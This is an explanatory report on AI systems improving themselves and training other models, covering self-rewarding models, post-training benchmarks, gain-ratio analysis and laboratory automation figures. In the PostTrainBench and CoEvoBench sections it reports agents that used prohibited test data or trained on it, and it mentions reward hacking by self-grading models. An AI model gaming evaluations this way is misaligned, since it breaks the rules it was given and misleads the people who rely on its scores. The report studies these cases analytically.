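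SEAL did nothing to prevent forgetting, so its result doesn't show how much forgetting is unavoidable. The paper suggests penalising self-edits that lower scores on earlier tasks, or restricting updates to directions that disturb old knowledge less. Still, forgetting is harder to manage in weights than in a scaffold, because an agent can undo one bad edit to its code and keep the rest, while going back to older weights also discards everything the model has learned since. The experiment tracked recall of facts, so it doesn't show whether the model also gets worse at writing self-edits.

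### A model that marks its own work

SEAL needs reference questions and answers for every passage. An earlier system did not need them because the model graded itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) observed that companies usually train assistants against a reward model, a separate program that predicts which answers people prefer. The reward model stays frozen, so its quality limits the assistant. They replaced it with the assistant itself.

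Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five against written criteria. It was then trained to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the updated model repeated the process. The test of its judging compared its rankings with human rankings of answers it had not trained on. The first column below shows a model trained without examples of judging. Iteration 1 was trained with them, and iterations 2 and 3 each follow a round of self-training.

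| Agreement with human rankings | No judging examples | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers in the right order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Whole ranking identical | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers given a perfect score that people also ranked best | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

Training on judging examples, which the researchers had filtered for agreement with human rankings, improved the judge's accuracy in ordering pairs the most, by 13.6 points. Self-training added 1.7 points and then 1.3, while the other two measures stalled or fell in the last round. The test set has only 541 examples, so a single score probably has a standard error of a point or more. Self-training seems to have improved the judge a little, but it is unclear whether the judge was still improving at the end. Yuan and colleagues ran only three iterations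 and expected the effect to level off in realistic settings.

The small gain came even though self-training included no new examples of judging. The researchers suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the same carry-over, and this result is some direct evidence for it. But judging well is only one part of improving a model well. The iteration 3 model won 47.7% of head-to-head comparisons with its predecessor and lost 12.5%, though each model had trained from a different starting point. Nobody compared the iteration 1 and iteration 2 models as trainers by having each prepare training data for copies of the same model. Average answer length also more than doubled over the three iterations, and the researchers acknowledge that length is known to correlate with higher quality ratings.

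Later researchers treated the judge as the weak point. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and encourages reward hacking. It describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, which also trains the judge by having the model evaluate its own judgements. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the existing methods still did poorly in mathematics, where Yuan and colleagues had also found little gain. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports that work on how self-rewarding could bring continuous improvement was still under way. Zweiger and colleagues prefer tests against outside data because a model that grades itself can learn only what it can already recognise as good. Self-grading can also mislead, as in the self-play experiment described earlier,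 where a model's approval of its own answers rose while their correctness did not.

### How well agents train other models

In SEAL and Self-Rewarding Language Models, people wrote the training program. Since early 2026, researchers have tested whether agents can write training programs themselves. Most of these tests concern post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions.

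*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100 graphics chip, with no starter code or data. It used four base models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, coding, writing, health advice and calling software functions. The agents could use the internet but could not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

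Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained. But worked examples in the prompt raised the base models' score to 18.1% without any training, so the best agent beat good prompting by about five points. As in Hyperagents, much of the early gain comes from output format. Rank and colleagues expect reaching about 30% to be relatively easy because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. Opus 4.6 raised the score on function calling, which has a strict format, from 1.5% to 75.9%.

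Agents sometimes beat a model's own developers on one narrow test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, Google was training a general assistant, while the agent had only that test to optimise. Some agents also cheated. A language model that checked the runs flagged Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of 84 runs, and flagged runs received the base model's score.

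Newer agents seem to be better at training models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% and Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. But people directed the development of these agents, so the trend is not a case of a model improving its own training.

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, isolated one part of the job, the choice of training data. Every agent worked on the same model, Qwen3.5-35B, with the same training service, and submitted only data and a few permitted settings. It saw the resulting score and could revise its data until it ran out of time or money, with limits of 16 hours and $500. Each new attempt trained from the original base model, so gains did not accumulate in the weights from one attempt to the next. Four agents worked on six tests:

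| Test | Base model | Best agent's model | Worst agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0% | 22.0% | 5.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 61.0% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2026, mathematics | 30.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 1.1% | 20.2% | 5.6% |

In 4 of the 24 combinations of agent and test, the trained model did worse than the original model. No agent led on every test, and each combination had only one run. Agents also chose their best attempt on the same tasks that produced the final scores, so the scores are not held-out results.

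Meng and colleagues report that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs (58%), and take this as a sign that agents can learn from feedback. The count alone is weak evidence, because the median run had 4.5 valid attempts. If those attempts were all equally good and differed only by luck, a later one would beat the first about three quarters of the time. However, some individual jumps are too large to be luck. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then reached 55%. The researchers also stress that 18 of the 23 runs that continued past their best attempt finished below it. Since no run can finish above its own best, that figure mainly shows that agents kept going after their best attempt.

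### Changing how a model learns

A better training algorithm helps every later model, including the one that might become the next agent, whereas better data mostly helps the model that trains on it. For this reason, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that if self-improvement compounds, most of the compounding must come from algorithms. They took ten research projects, each with its own training or model-editing algorithm, and gave agents four hours on one graphics chip to improve the code. The benchmark then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scored the result.

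Scores run linearly from 0.1 for the project's original algorithm to 1.0 for a perfect result. The average over 29 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250 over its five effort settings and 0.288 at its best one. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent produced something worse than the original or nothing usable. On five of the ten tasks, no attempt scored above 0.18.

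The largest gains often came from replacing the original method. One project used reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and the model trained with the original code solved 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents raised this to 100% by generating puzzles, labelling each step with the best move and training the model to imitate those moves. This is sensible engineering, but it relies on a program that can find the best moves in Sokoban, so it offers little help in training the next agent.

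Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 altered only how the training ran, for example its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, such as its objective or its source of supervision, and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. The researchers caution that stronger agents made such changes more often, so the gap does not measure the effect of the changes alone. They conclude that today's agents "recover a competent default rather than design past one". Nearly all the agents in PostTrainBench likewise relied on ordinary fine-tuning and spent their effort on data and settings.

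### Who runs the next round

None of the three benchmarks has the trained model train the next one. The models in PostTrainBench have at most about 4 billion weights and would be poorly suited to running a ten-hour research project. In AI4AI-Bench, the resulting models include an image generator and a model with most of its weights removed, and the agents submit only source code.

Meng and colleagues came closest in a side experiment in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 tried to retrain a copy of itself to fix software bugs. The original model solved 33% of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Over seven attempts, the agent fixed faults in its training data, such as tool-call results that a conversion script had dropped, and the score rose from 8% to 21%. It then trained a version for one step on one tiny example, to check whether the training process was doing damage. That version scored 22%, and the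 agent chose it as its final model.

A model that has barely changed should score about the same as the untouched one, so the 11-point gap may come from chance or from a difference in how the two were run. Either way, training on the agent's best real data did no better than almost no training. Meng and colleagues suggest that Kimi K2.6 was hard to improve because it was already capable. The original Kimi was the researcher throughout, and there was no better version to replace it.

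A more recent paper, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), describes a large supply of runnable post-training tasks, whose records can be used to teach a model to post-train other models. This extends SEAL's idea from writing training data to the whole post-training process. To test for a second-order gain, researchers could have the agent post-train a copy of the same base model before and after this training, on the same budget, and compare the results. The process would be recursive only if the improved agent then trained its own successor.

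## Do the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next?

Improvement compounds only if gains don't shrink over successive rounds that use equal resources, but in the experiments so far they have shrunk. Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the time between accepted rewrites in AIDE² did not steadily shorten. Neither result shows whether the improver stopped getting better or the remaining problems got harder. Results from MetaRSI, the system in a September 2026 preprint, allow a rough separation of these two explanations. Starting from the same system, its rewritten improver produced nearly 50% more gain than the original, yet the gains still fell from round to round.

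### The ratio between successive gains

Suppose that every round costs the same and brings gains of g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on. The ratio

c = gₙ₊₁ / gₙ

shows where the process is heading. If c is constant and below 1, the total gain can never exceed g₁/(1 − c). With a first gain of 10 points and c = 0.5, the next gains are 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the total approaches 20 points without passing it. With c = 1, every round adds 10 points. With c = 1.2, the fifth round adds about 21, and progress accelerates. Chalmers's example of gains that halve in each generation is the case c = 0.5.

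In real experiments c varies from round to round, and the total is certain to converge only if c stays below some fixed number smaller than 1. For example, if round n adds 10/n points, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. They keep shrinking, but c rises towards 1 and the total has no limit, although it takes about 12,000 rounds to reach 100 points. The condition of equal cost also matters, because a system whose compute doubles every round can show steady gains while the gain per unit of compute falls.

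Two things change between rounds. The improver may get better, and the faults that remain may be harder to fix. Suppose that rewriting makes the improver r times as productive from a given start, and that any one improver achieves only a fraction h as much on the new system as on the old one. Then

c = r × h

If h is 0.5, the improver must double its productivity in every round to keep the gains constant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly separates two factors in a theoretical model of AI development. "Recursive gain" is the effect of stronger AI on later research productivity, and "frontier hardness" is the decline in that productivity as capability advances. The model also allows for losses and delays between a research result and a working successor.

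### Scores that stop at 100%

Most of the experiments in this field use scores with a maximum. A system that solves 40% of its test tasks has only 60 points left to gain, however many rounds it runs and however good its improver becomes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* states this as a theorem. If quality V cannot exceed 1 and round t raises it by ηₜ, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

where V₀ is the starting quality. The gains must therefore approach zero in the end, but they need not shrink from the start. Gains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points add up to 31, which fits easily into a space of 60. A maximum score alone does not explain why gains fall when a system is still far below it.

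A partial remedy is to measure the share of remaining failures that each round removes. A system that goes from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5% has halved its failures twice, although its second gain is half the size of the first. This measure removes the arithmetic effect of the maximum score, but the last failures are probably the hardest to fix. Researchers can instead use scores without a fixed maximum, such as program speed, or measure the work needed for a further gain.

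*From Grind to Grasp* takes the last approach and points out a limit. If the required gain stays the same and researchers count work in whole steps, a process that starts at 20 steps can become shorter at most 19 times. A longer sequence of improvements needs larger gains or harder inputs along the way. In one of the paper's examples, a search procedure sorts its data into sections as it works. Each round takes less work than the last because of the index that the previous round left behind, and undoing the first division made in a round removes the reduction in work. The procedure meets the paper's test for recursive gain over several rounds, but the structure of the task guarantees the reductions.

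Lucky selection can also look like diminishing returns, because each new record needs more luck than the last. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, guards against this by using tasks in each round that no earlier round has used. On PlanBench, a planning benchmark, a new generation replaces its predecessor only if it wins by at least 1.645 standard errors on these new tasks, a threshold that a change with no real effect would pass about one time in twenty.

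These measures still mix the improver's progress with the difficulty of what remains. Chen and colleagues therefore accept a claim of compounding only if repeated same-start comparisons show improver gains growing over a stated number of rounds, and the total cost is reported. They don't consider a few successful rounds or accelerating development scores sufficient.

### A better improver with shrinking gains

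MetaRSI uses three procedures to improve a system. One writes training data from the system's own attempts, another edits the scaffold, and a third trains the weights. Each follows a written policy for diagnosing failures and proposing changes. A scheduler decides which procedure runs next and can have a policy rewritten. At the end of each round, which Tan and colleagues call a term, another agent revises the scheduler's instructions in a "meta-update". The agent making this revision never changes, and none of the agents can alter the final tests or the rule for releasing a new version.

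The main target was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that filled every role in its own improvement. Its average score on four benchmarks started at 40.0% and rose by 10.9 points in the first term. In the second term, the original and updated improvers each worked on a copy of the released system. This is the matched comparison that Chen and colleagues counted. Both branches then continued to the fifth term.

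| | Without the meta-update | With the meta-update |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in term 1, before the split | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Gain in term 2, from identical systems | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total after five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |
| Average ratio c, terms 2 to 5 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Total if c stayed the same forever | 21.5 | 28.1 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. Term 5 is three steps after term 2, so the first ratio is the cube root of 0.7/4.9. Both branches were close to their limits by term 5.

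The second term gives values for r and h. The original improver gained 10.9 points from the first system and 4.9 from its successor, so h was about 0.45. The updated improver gained 7.2 points where the original gained 4.9, so r was about 1.47. Their product, 0.66, is the ratio of the updated improver's 7.2 points to the previous term's 10.9. The update would have had to make the improver 2.2 times as productive to keep the gains level. The second-order gain was large but made up for less than half of the lost productivity.

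The maximum score does not explain why the gains shrank. The share of remaining failures that the system removed also fell, from about 10% in term 2 to 2% in term 5 without the meta-update, and from 15% to 4% with it. With the meta-update, the average score at the end was still only about 66%.

The gap between the two branches grew by 2.3 points in term 2 but by only 0.7 in term 5. Tan and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as compounding, because the total gap rose from 2.3 points in term 2 to 5.5 in term 5. After the second term the branches were also working on different systems, so the later gaps do not compare branches with the same starting point. To test for compounding, the researchers would have to repeat the split at terms 3, 4 and 5.

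The branch without the meta-update still rewrote its procedures' policies, so its improver was not quite frozen either. But only 38% of its accepted edits were still in use one term later, compared with 68% in the other branch. Tan and colleagues cite this, along with better decisions about which procedure to run, as a reason for the difference between the branches' results.

### How firm the MetaRSI numbers are

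Each figure is an average over five runs, and the main results are reported without margins of error. The AIME mathematics test has 60 problems and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so single scores are noisy. If every task's result were independent, the difference between two five-run averages over the four benchmarks would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the updated improver's 2.3-point advantage would be about 1.7 standard errors. Repeated attempts at the same tasks vary less than that, but differences between runs of the improvement process add noise. The updated improver did better on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. This is encouraging, but it would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the two improvers were equally good.

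The ratios are less certain than the gains. A one-point error in the term 5 gain would move either ratio to about 0.7, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.58 means little. It is much safer to conclude that both are below 1, since a ratio of 1 would require term 5 to gain as much as term 2.

Independent confirmation would add more than further runs by the same team. The team has released its scaffold software and the scaffolds its runs produced, so others can check them. Repeating the improver comparison would also require the rewritten policies and scheduler. Later work that cites MetaRSI, such as the CoEvoBench benchmark, does not rerun the comparison.

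A second experiment in the same preprint is consistent with the first. Six leading models ran the loop on themselves for three terms on Terminal-Bench 2.1, changing their scaffolds but not their weights. Their average score rose from 80.0% to 91.3%, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The second gain was 0.38 times the first, and the third was 0.43 times the second. These models had less room to improve, but the share of remaining failures that each term removed also fell, from 37% to 22% to 12%. Models with lower starting scores generally had larger second gains relative to their first, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the amount of useful scaffold editing left determines the pace of improvement. The experiment did not compare older and newer improvers, so it does not show whether any of the six became better at improving.

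### Most of the gain comes first

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same slowdown with stronger improvers and a weaker target. Five leading models each acted as a researcher, with 24 hours, four GPUs and $100 to spend on a teacher model that could help write training data. Each had to build an agent from a small base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and a minimal scaffold, by training the weights, rewriting the scaffold or both. Depending on the field, the agent had to repair software, operate a terminal, use apps, handle telecom customer service, or call tools over many turns. Each researcher had three runs in each of the five fields.

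The researchers could study one set of tasks in full. They saw only scores on a second set, which they used to compare versions, and used a third set for the final test. The table gives the average score on the final test, weighted so that each field's gap counts equally. The starting agent scored 1.1, and a reference system combining the developer's instruction-trained version of the model with a good scaffold scored 37.4.

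| Researcher | Average score | Share of the gap closed | Runs with confirmed rule violations, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.2 | 83% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.2 | 64% | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12.2 | 31% | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.4 | 23% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.9 | 19% | 7 |

All 22 violations involved access to prohibited data, and in six of those runs the researcher also trained on it. The benchmark scored these runs with the original weights instead of the trained ones. Results also varied a lot among runs without violations. Astra's three telecom agents solved 37%, 96% and 88% of the tasks. Retesting finished agents on three of the benchmarks gave standard deviations of only 0.4 to 2.4 points, so most of that variation came from the research rather than the scoring.

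In runs that improved on the starting agent, the first version a researcher submitted for scoring typically brought about three quarters of the total gain. It was the largest single step in 25 of 28 such runs without violations. If every version had taken the same time and gains had shrunk by a constant ratio c, this would imply c of about 0.25. The first version probably took longer than later ones because it included the initial study of the problem, so the true ratio may be higher. Part of the first gain also came from one-time repairs, such as fixing the untrained model's inability to follow the required action format on the software tasks.

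Later versions set new records less often. In runs with at least five versions, the share of versions that beat all earlier ones fell by more than half from the first half of the later work to the second. Records would become rarer even if all versions were equally good, since the tenth of ten such versions has only a one in ten chance of being the best. To account for this, Xiao and colleagues shuffled the order of versions within each run. Versions from the first half set records more often than in the shuffled runs, but those from the second half did not.

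### Where the loop breaks

A change to one part of an agent can undo the gains from a change to another. In one of Astra's runs with apps, training the model raised the number of selection tasks solved from 30 to 35 out of 51. Astra then gave the scaffold better tools, and the untrained model solved 38 tasks with them while the trained one solved only 34. Astra had to collect new examples with the new scaffold and train again, which raised the number to 42. On the final test, that agent solved 22 of 51 tasks. This was still more than the reference system solved, but the drop from 42 shows that scores used for selection exaggerate progress.

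The same dependence appeared across the benchmark. Among 35 submitted systems with trained weights, the average score was 19.8% with the scaffold that the researcher had built and 2.6% with the reference scaffold. The instruction-trained model, which had not adapted to either scaffold, did better with the reference one. Each improvement can therefore undo part of an earlier one, which the next round must then recover. To address this, MetaRSI retests the system after any change to the scaffold or weights and does not train on data collected before the change. Tan and colleagues argue that the effort of describing a changed system again, rather than the effort of changing it, limits how fast such loops can run.

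Xiao and colleagues compared Astra with Qwen3.8-max, which carried out the same steps but relied less on the results when deciding what to do next. On the software tasks, Astra first rewrote the interface to suit the untrained model, then tried a short training run and stopped training when the score fell. Qwen decided to train before checking whether training was necessary, and compared its model with the untrained one only late in the run. On the terminal tasks, Qwen's trained model did no better than the original. Qwen attributed this to a shortage of data, generated more and trained again. It also often chose between versions of its model by their scores on the tasks that had supplied its training data, which favours versions that have memorised those tasks.

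Over 15 runs each, Kimi K3 averaged 6.9 training jobs per run and Astra averaged 2.0. With the same scaffold, Kimi's submitted weights scored 2.9 points higher than the original weights, and Astra's scored 13.0 points higher. Better judgement may therefore explain much of the difference between researchers, but it did not prevent the slowdown. In the longest run, Astra produced 16 versions, and only two set a new record in the long stretch after the early gains. For both, Astra revised the scaffold and then retrained the model to suit it.

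Xiao and colleagues call this process recursive improvement because each version builds on the last and on the feedback from it. But the same model does the research throughout, and the small agent it builds never takes over. Apart from what the model learns from its own notes and results during a run, r is fixed at 1, so the decline mostly reflects h. *CoEvoBench* shows how quickly a capable, unchanging improver runs short of useful changes. One could test whether a better improver would keep the gains going by giving several models copies of an agent that Astra had already improved.

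### Does a frozen model set a ceiling?

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* gives a general reason why an agent's gains must end if its language model never changes. Write W for the frozen weights and C for the scaffold. The argument has two assumptions:

- Rewriting C can extend what the system is able to reach without any change to W. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, keep it, and then find fixes that it had no way to check before.
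- There is a maximum quality V*(W) that the system cannot exceed with any scaffold the model is able to construct.

The gains then add up to at most the distance between the starting quality and the ceiling, V*(W). Scaffold edits can bring the system closer to that ceiling, but only a change to the weights or the architecture can raise it. Running several agents with the same frozen model and keeping the best answer does not raise it either, because the best answer can be no better than the best agent's ceiling.

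The mathematics is sound, and the researchers checked the algebra with proof software. But the result depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The result also leaves the height of the ceiling unknown. V*(W) covers every scaffold the model could build, including large programs that do much of the work themselves, so the ceiling may be far above anything the system has reached. Until the system gets near it, gains can grow from round to round, as in the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The researchers accept that neither assumption is a theorem and that a frozen model guarantees only an eventual limit, so they want safety audits to follow changes to the scaffold as well as the model.

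Tan and colleagues make a related claim about systems that do change their weights. MetaRSI trains on examples the model wrote itself, always starting from the same base version. They argue that such a loop can only strengthen and rearrange abilities the model already has, because a model cannot write reliable lessons about something it does not know, so new ability has to come from outside sources such as documents, instruments, human experts or test results. The claim fits the falling gains in their experiments, but they offer it as a hypothesis that later work could refute. It is also unclear how much this limits such systems in practice, since any loop with a reliable test receives some information from outside.

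The data in *Audit the Scaffold* give the ceiling argument only weak support. In one experiment, two Claude models had four attempts at each of 55 real bug reports. The average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and 0.033 for the weaker model, Haiku 4.5, and from 0.156 to 0.068 and 0.029 for the stronger one, Sonnet. The averages include tasks that were already solved and could gain nothing more, so each round had fewer tasks left to improve, and those were harder. The program also stopped as soon as an attempt passed. Either effect could explain part of the decline even without a ceiling set by the model.

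The second data set covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. Changes also shrank, somewhat more gradually, in sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. Starting with large changes and finishing with small ones is a normal way to write software, so the pattern can arise without a fixed limit on what the programmer can achieve. In both data sets, the agents were revising a piece of software rather than their own scaffolds, so neither directly tests either assumption.

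Better evidence comes from a comparison by Xue and Yang (2026), which the researchers cite. Xue and Yang let a language model design its own improvement process while it ran. This beat more rigid procedures with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one. The result is consistent with the model limiting what a scaffold can do, but a weaker model might also be worse at designing scaffolds.

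The researchers propose an experiment but have not run it. It would hold the model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. The agent would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds with each scaffold, continuing after a success. For each scaffold, researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If their hypothesis is right, that share should rise from one scaffold to the next, and only the agent that writes its own tools should be able to raise its own plateau during a run. If the share stays flat, rewriting the scaffold does not let the model solve more tasks. If every version slows down as human programmers do, the ordinary course of editing is enough to explain the data.

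## Is AI speeding up its own development at the laboratories?

At the companies that build the leading AI models, people and AI systems build each new model together, and that model then helps build the next. The companies' own figures show that AI does a fast-growing share of this work, but not how much sooner each new model arrives as a result. In the most detailed published calculation, by nine economists, the feedback from better AI to faster research is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for progress to accelerate by itself. The calculation is rough, and some published estimates would reverse its conclusion.

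### More work, faster progress and accelerating progress

Suppose a laboratory's training methods double in efficiency every 12 months. AI agents then start writing most of its code, but the supply of chips still limits its experiments, and the next doubling also takes 12 months. AI is doing more of the work, but progress is no faster. If the agents shorten the doubling time to 8 months and it stays there, progress is faster but its rate is constant. The rate keeps rising only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, for example from 8 months to 7 and then 6.

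Even shrinking doubling times would not prove AI was the cause, because laboratories keep adding people and chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025 and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. They therefore ask whether AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning it would speed up even if the number of people, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing.

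### When progress would accelerate by itself

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it reads

Ȧ/A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, usually measured as algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the training compute, A has doubled. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% if effort stays the same.

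With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth slows down. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found this pattern, in which steady progress takes ever more research effort. AI could change it by supplying the effort. If AI systems do the research, and better algorithms let the same chips do proportionally more of it, R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

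Ȧ/A = k A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. That factor is about 0.87 if λ − β is 0.2, and about 1.15 if it is −0.2. The table starts both cases, and the borderline one, with a doubling time of 12 months.

| λ − β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
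|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| −0.2 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 41.8 |

In the first row, the doubling times add up to less than eight years however many doublings there are, so the equation makes A infinite within that time. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case. No real technology could follow the equation that far, since the exponents would change along the way. In the last row AI also does all the research, yet progress keeps slowing, so machines that can design better machines, as in Good's argument, are not enough for an explosion. The sign of λ − β determines whether yearly growth speeds up or slows down, as the ratio c did for rounds of equal cost.

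### What the laboratories measure

Outsiders cannot run a same-start comparison on a company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public tests show a lot about what models can do, but that measuring how much they speed up AI development takes evidence from inside the companies. The companies choose what to publish, and Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of 1,250 papers that this limits what outsiders can see of the field's most advanced work. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures below are the companies' measurements of themselves.

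Anthropic published the broadest measure in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's research and development work on a scale from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of it was at level 5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as the system finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement. Anthropic drew the ratings from Slack messages and other internal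 records, and describes the index as a prototype.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures who does the work, not how long it takes. If its percentages were shares of working time, Claude finished the work it leads instantly, and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work and the index doesn't measure the time saved there. It could also be smaller, because people still have to supervise the work Claude leads.

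OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company reached that verdict "according to our measurements", and also published several figures on how its research staff use coding agents:

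- By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the total had been less than one.
- The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile the figure was more than $7,000.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025.
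- Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The first figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. An agent that spends a night on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. The rise in experiments is a closer measure of progress, but OpenAI's computing power also grew over the period, and the company does not separate that effect from the agents' contribution.

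A smaller finding suggests that agents remove some delays. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where posts rose to make up for the decline.

High-level planning still accounts for very little of what the agents write, and people decide which ideas to pursue and which results to believe. OpenAI expects these tasks to become the bottlenecks as agents take over the rest, so it expects overall progress to rise less than its figures on code and experiments. It bases its claim that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" on a broad impression among staff, and finds the data consistent with that impression.

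Anthropic has already met one such bottleneck in code review. The essay *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers each added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people have to review that code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review became the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If writing and reviewing each took half of an engineer's time, making the writing eight times as fast would make the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

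Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with that model, estimated a roughly fourfold gain in their productivity from AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. Neither survey is strong evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

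### Is the feedback strong enough?

The growth condition above assumed that research effort rises in proportion to A. In practice AI does part of the work, so effort rises by less. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by splitting the feedback into three factors. Progress accelerates by itself if

(λ/β) × s × ε > 1

Here s measures how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms, and ε measures how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI. If s × ε equals 1, effort rises in proportion to A, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

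The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' results on many tests. The relation between this index and training compute gives s ≈ 6.5. If better algorithms are equivalent to more compute, this means that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points.

The ratio λ/β can be calculated from two growth rates. When technology grows at a steady rate, the extra research effort just offsets the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. The economists use an estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and assume that research effort also tripled each year. The ratio is then 1, the borderline case in the table above.

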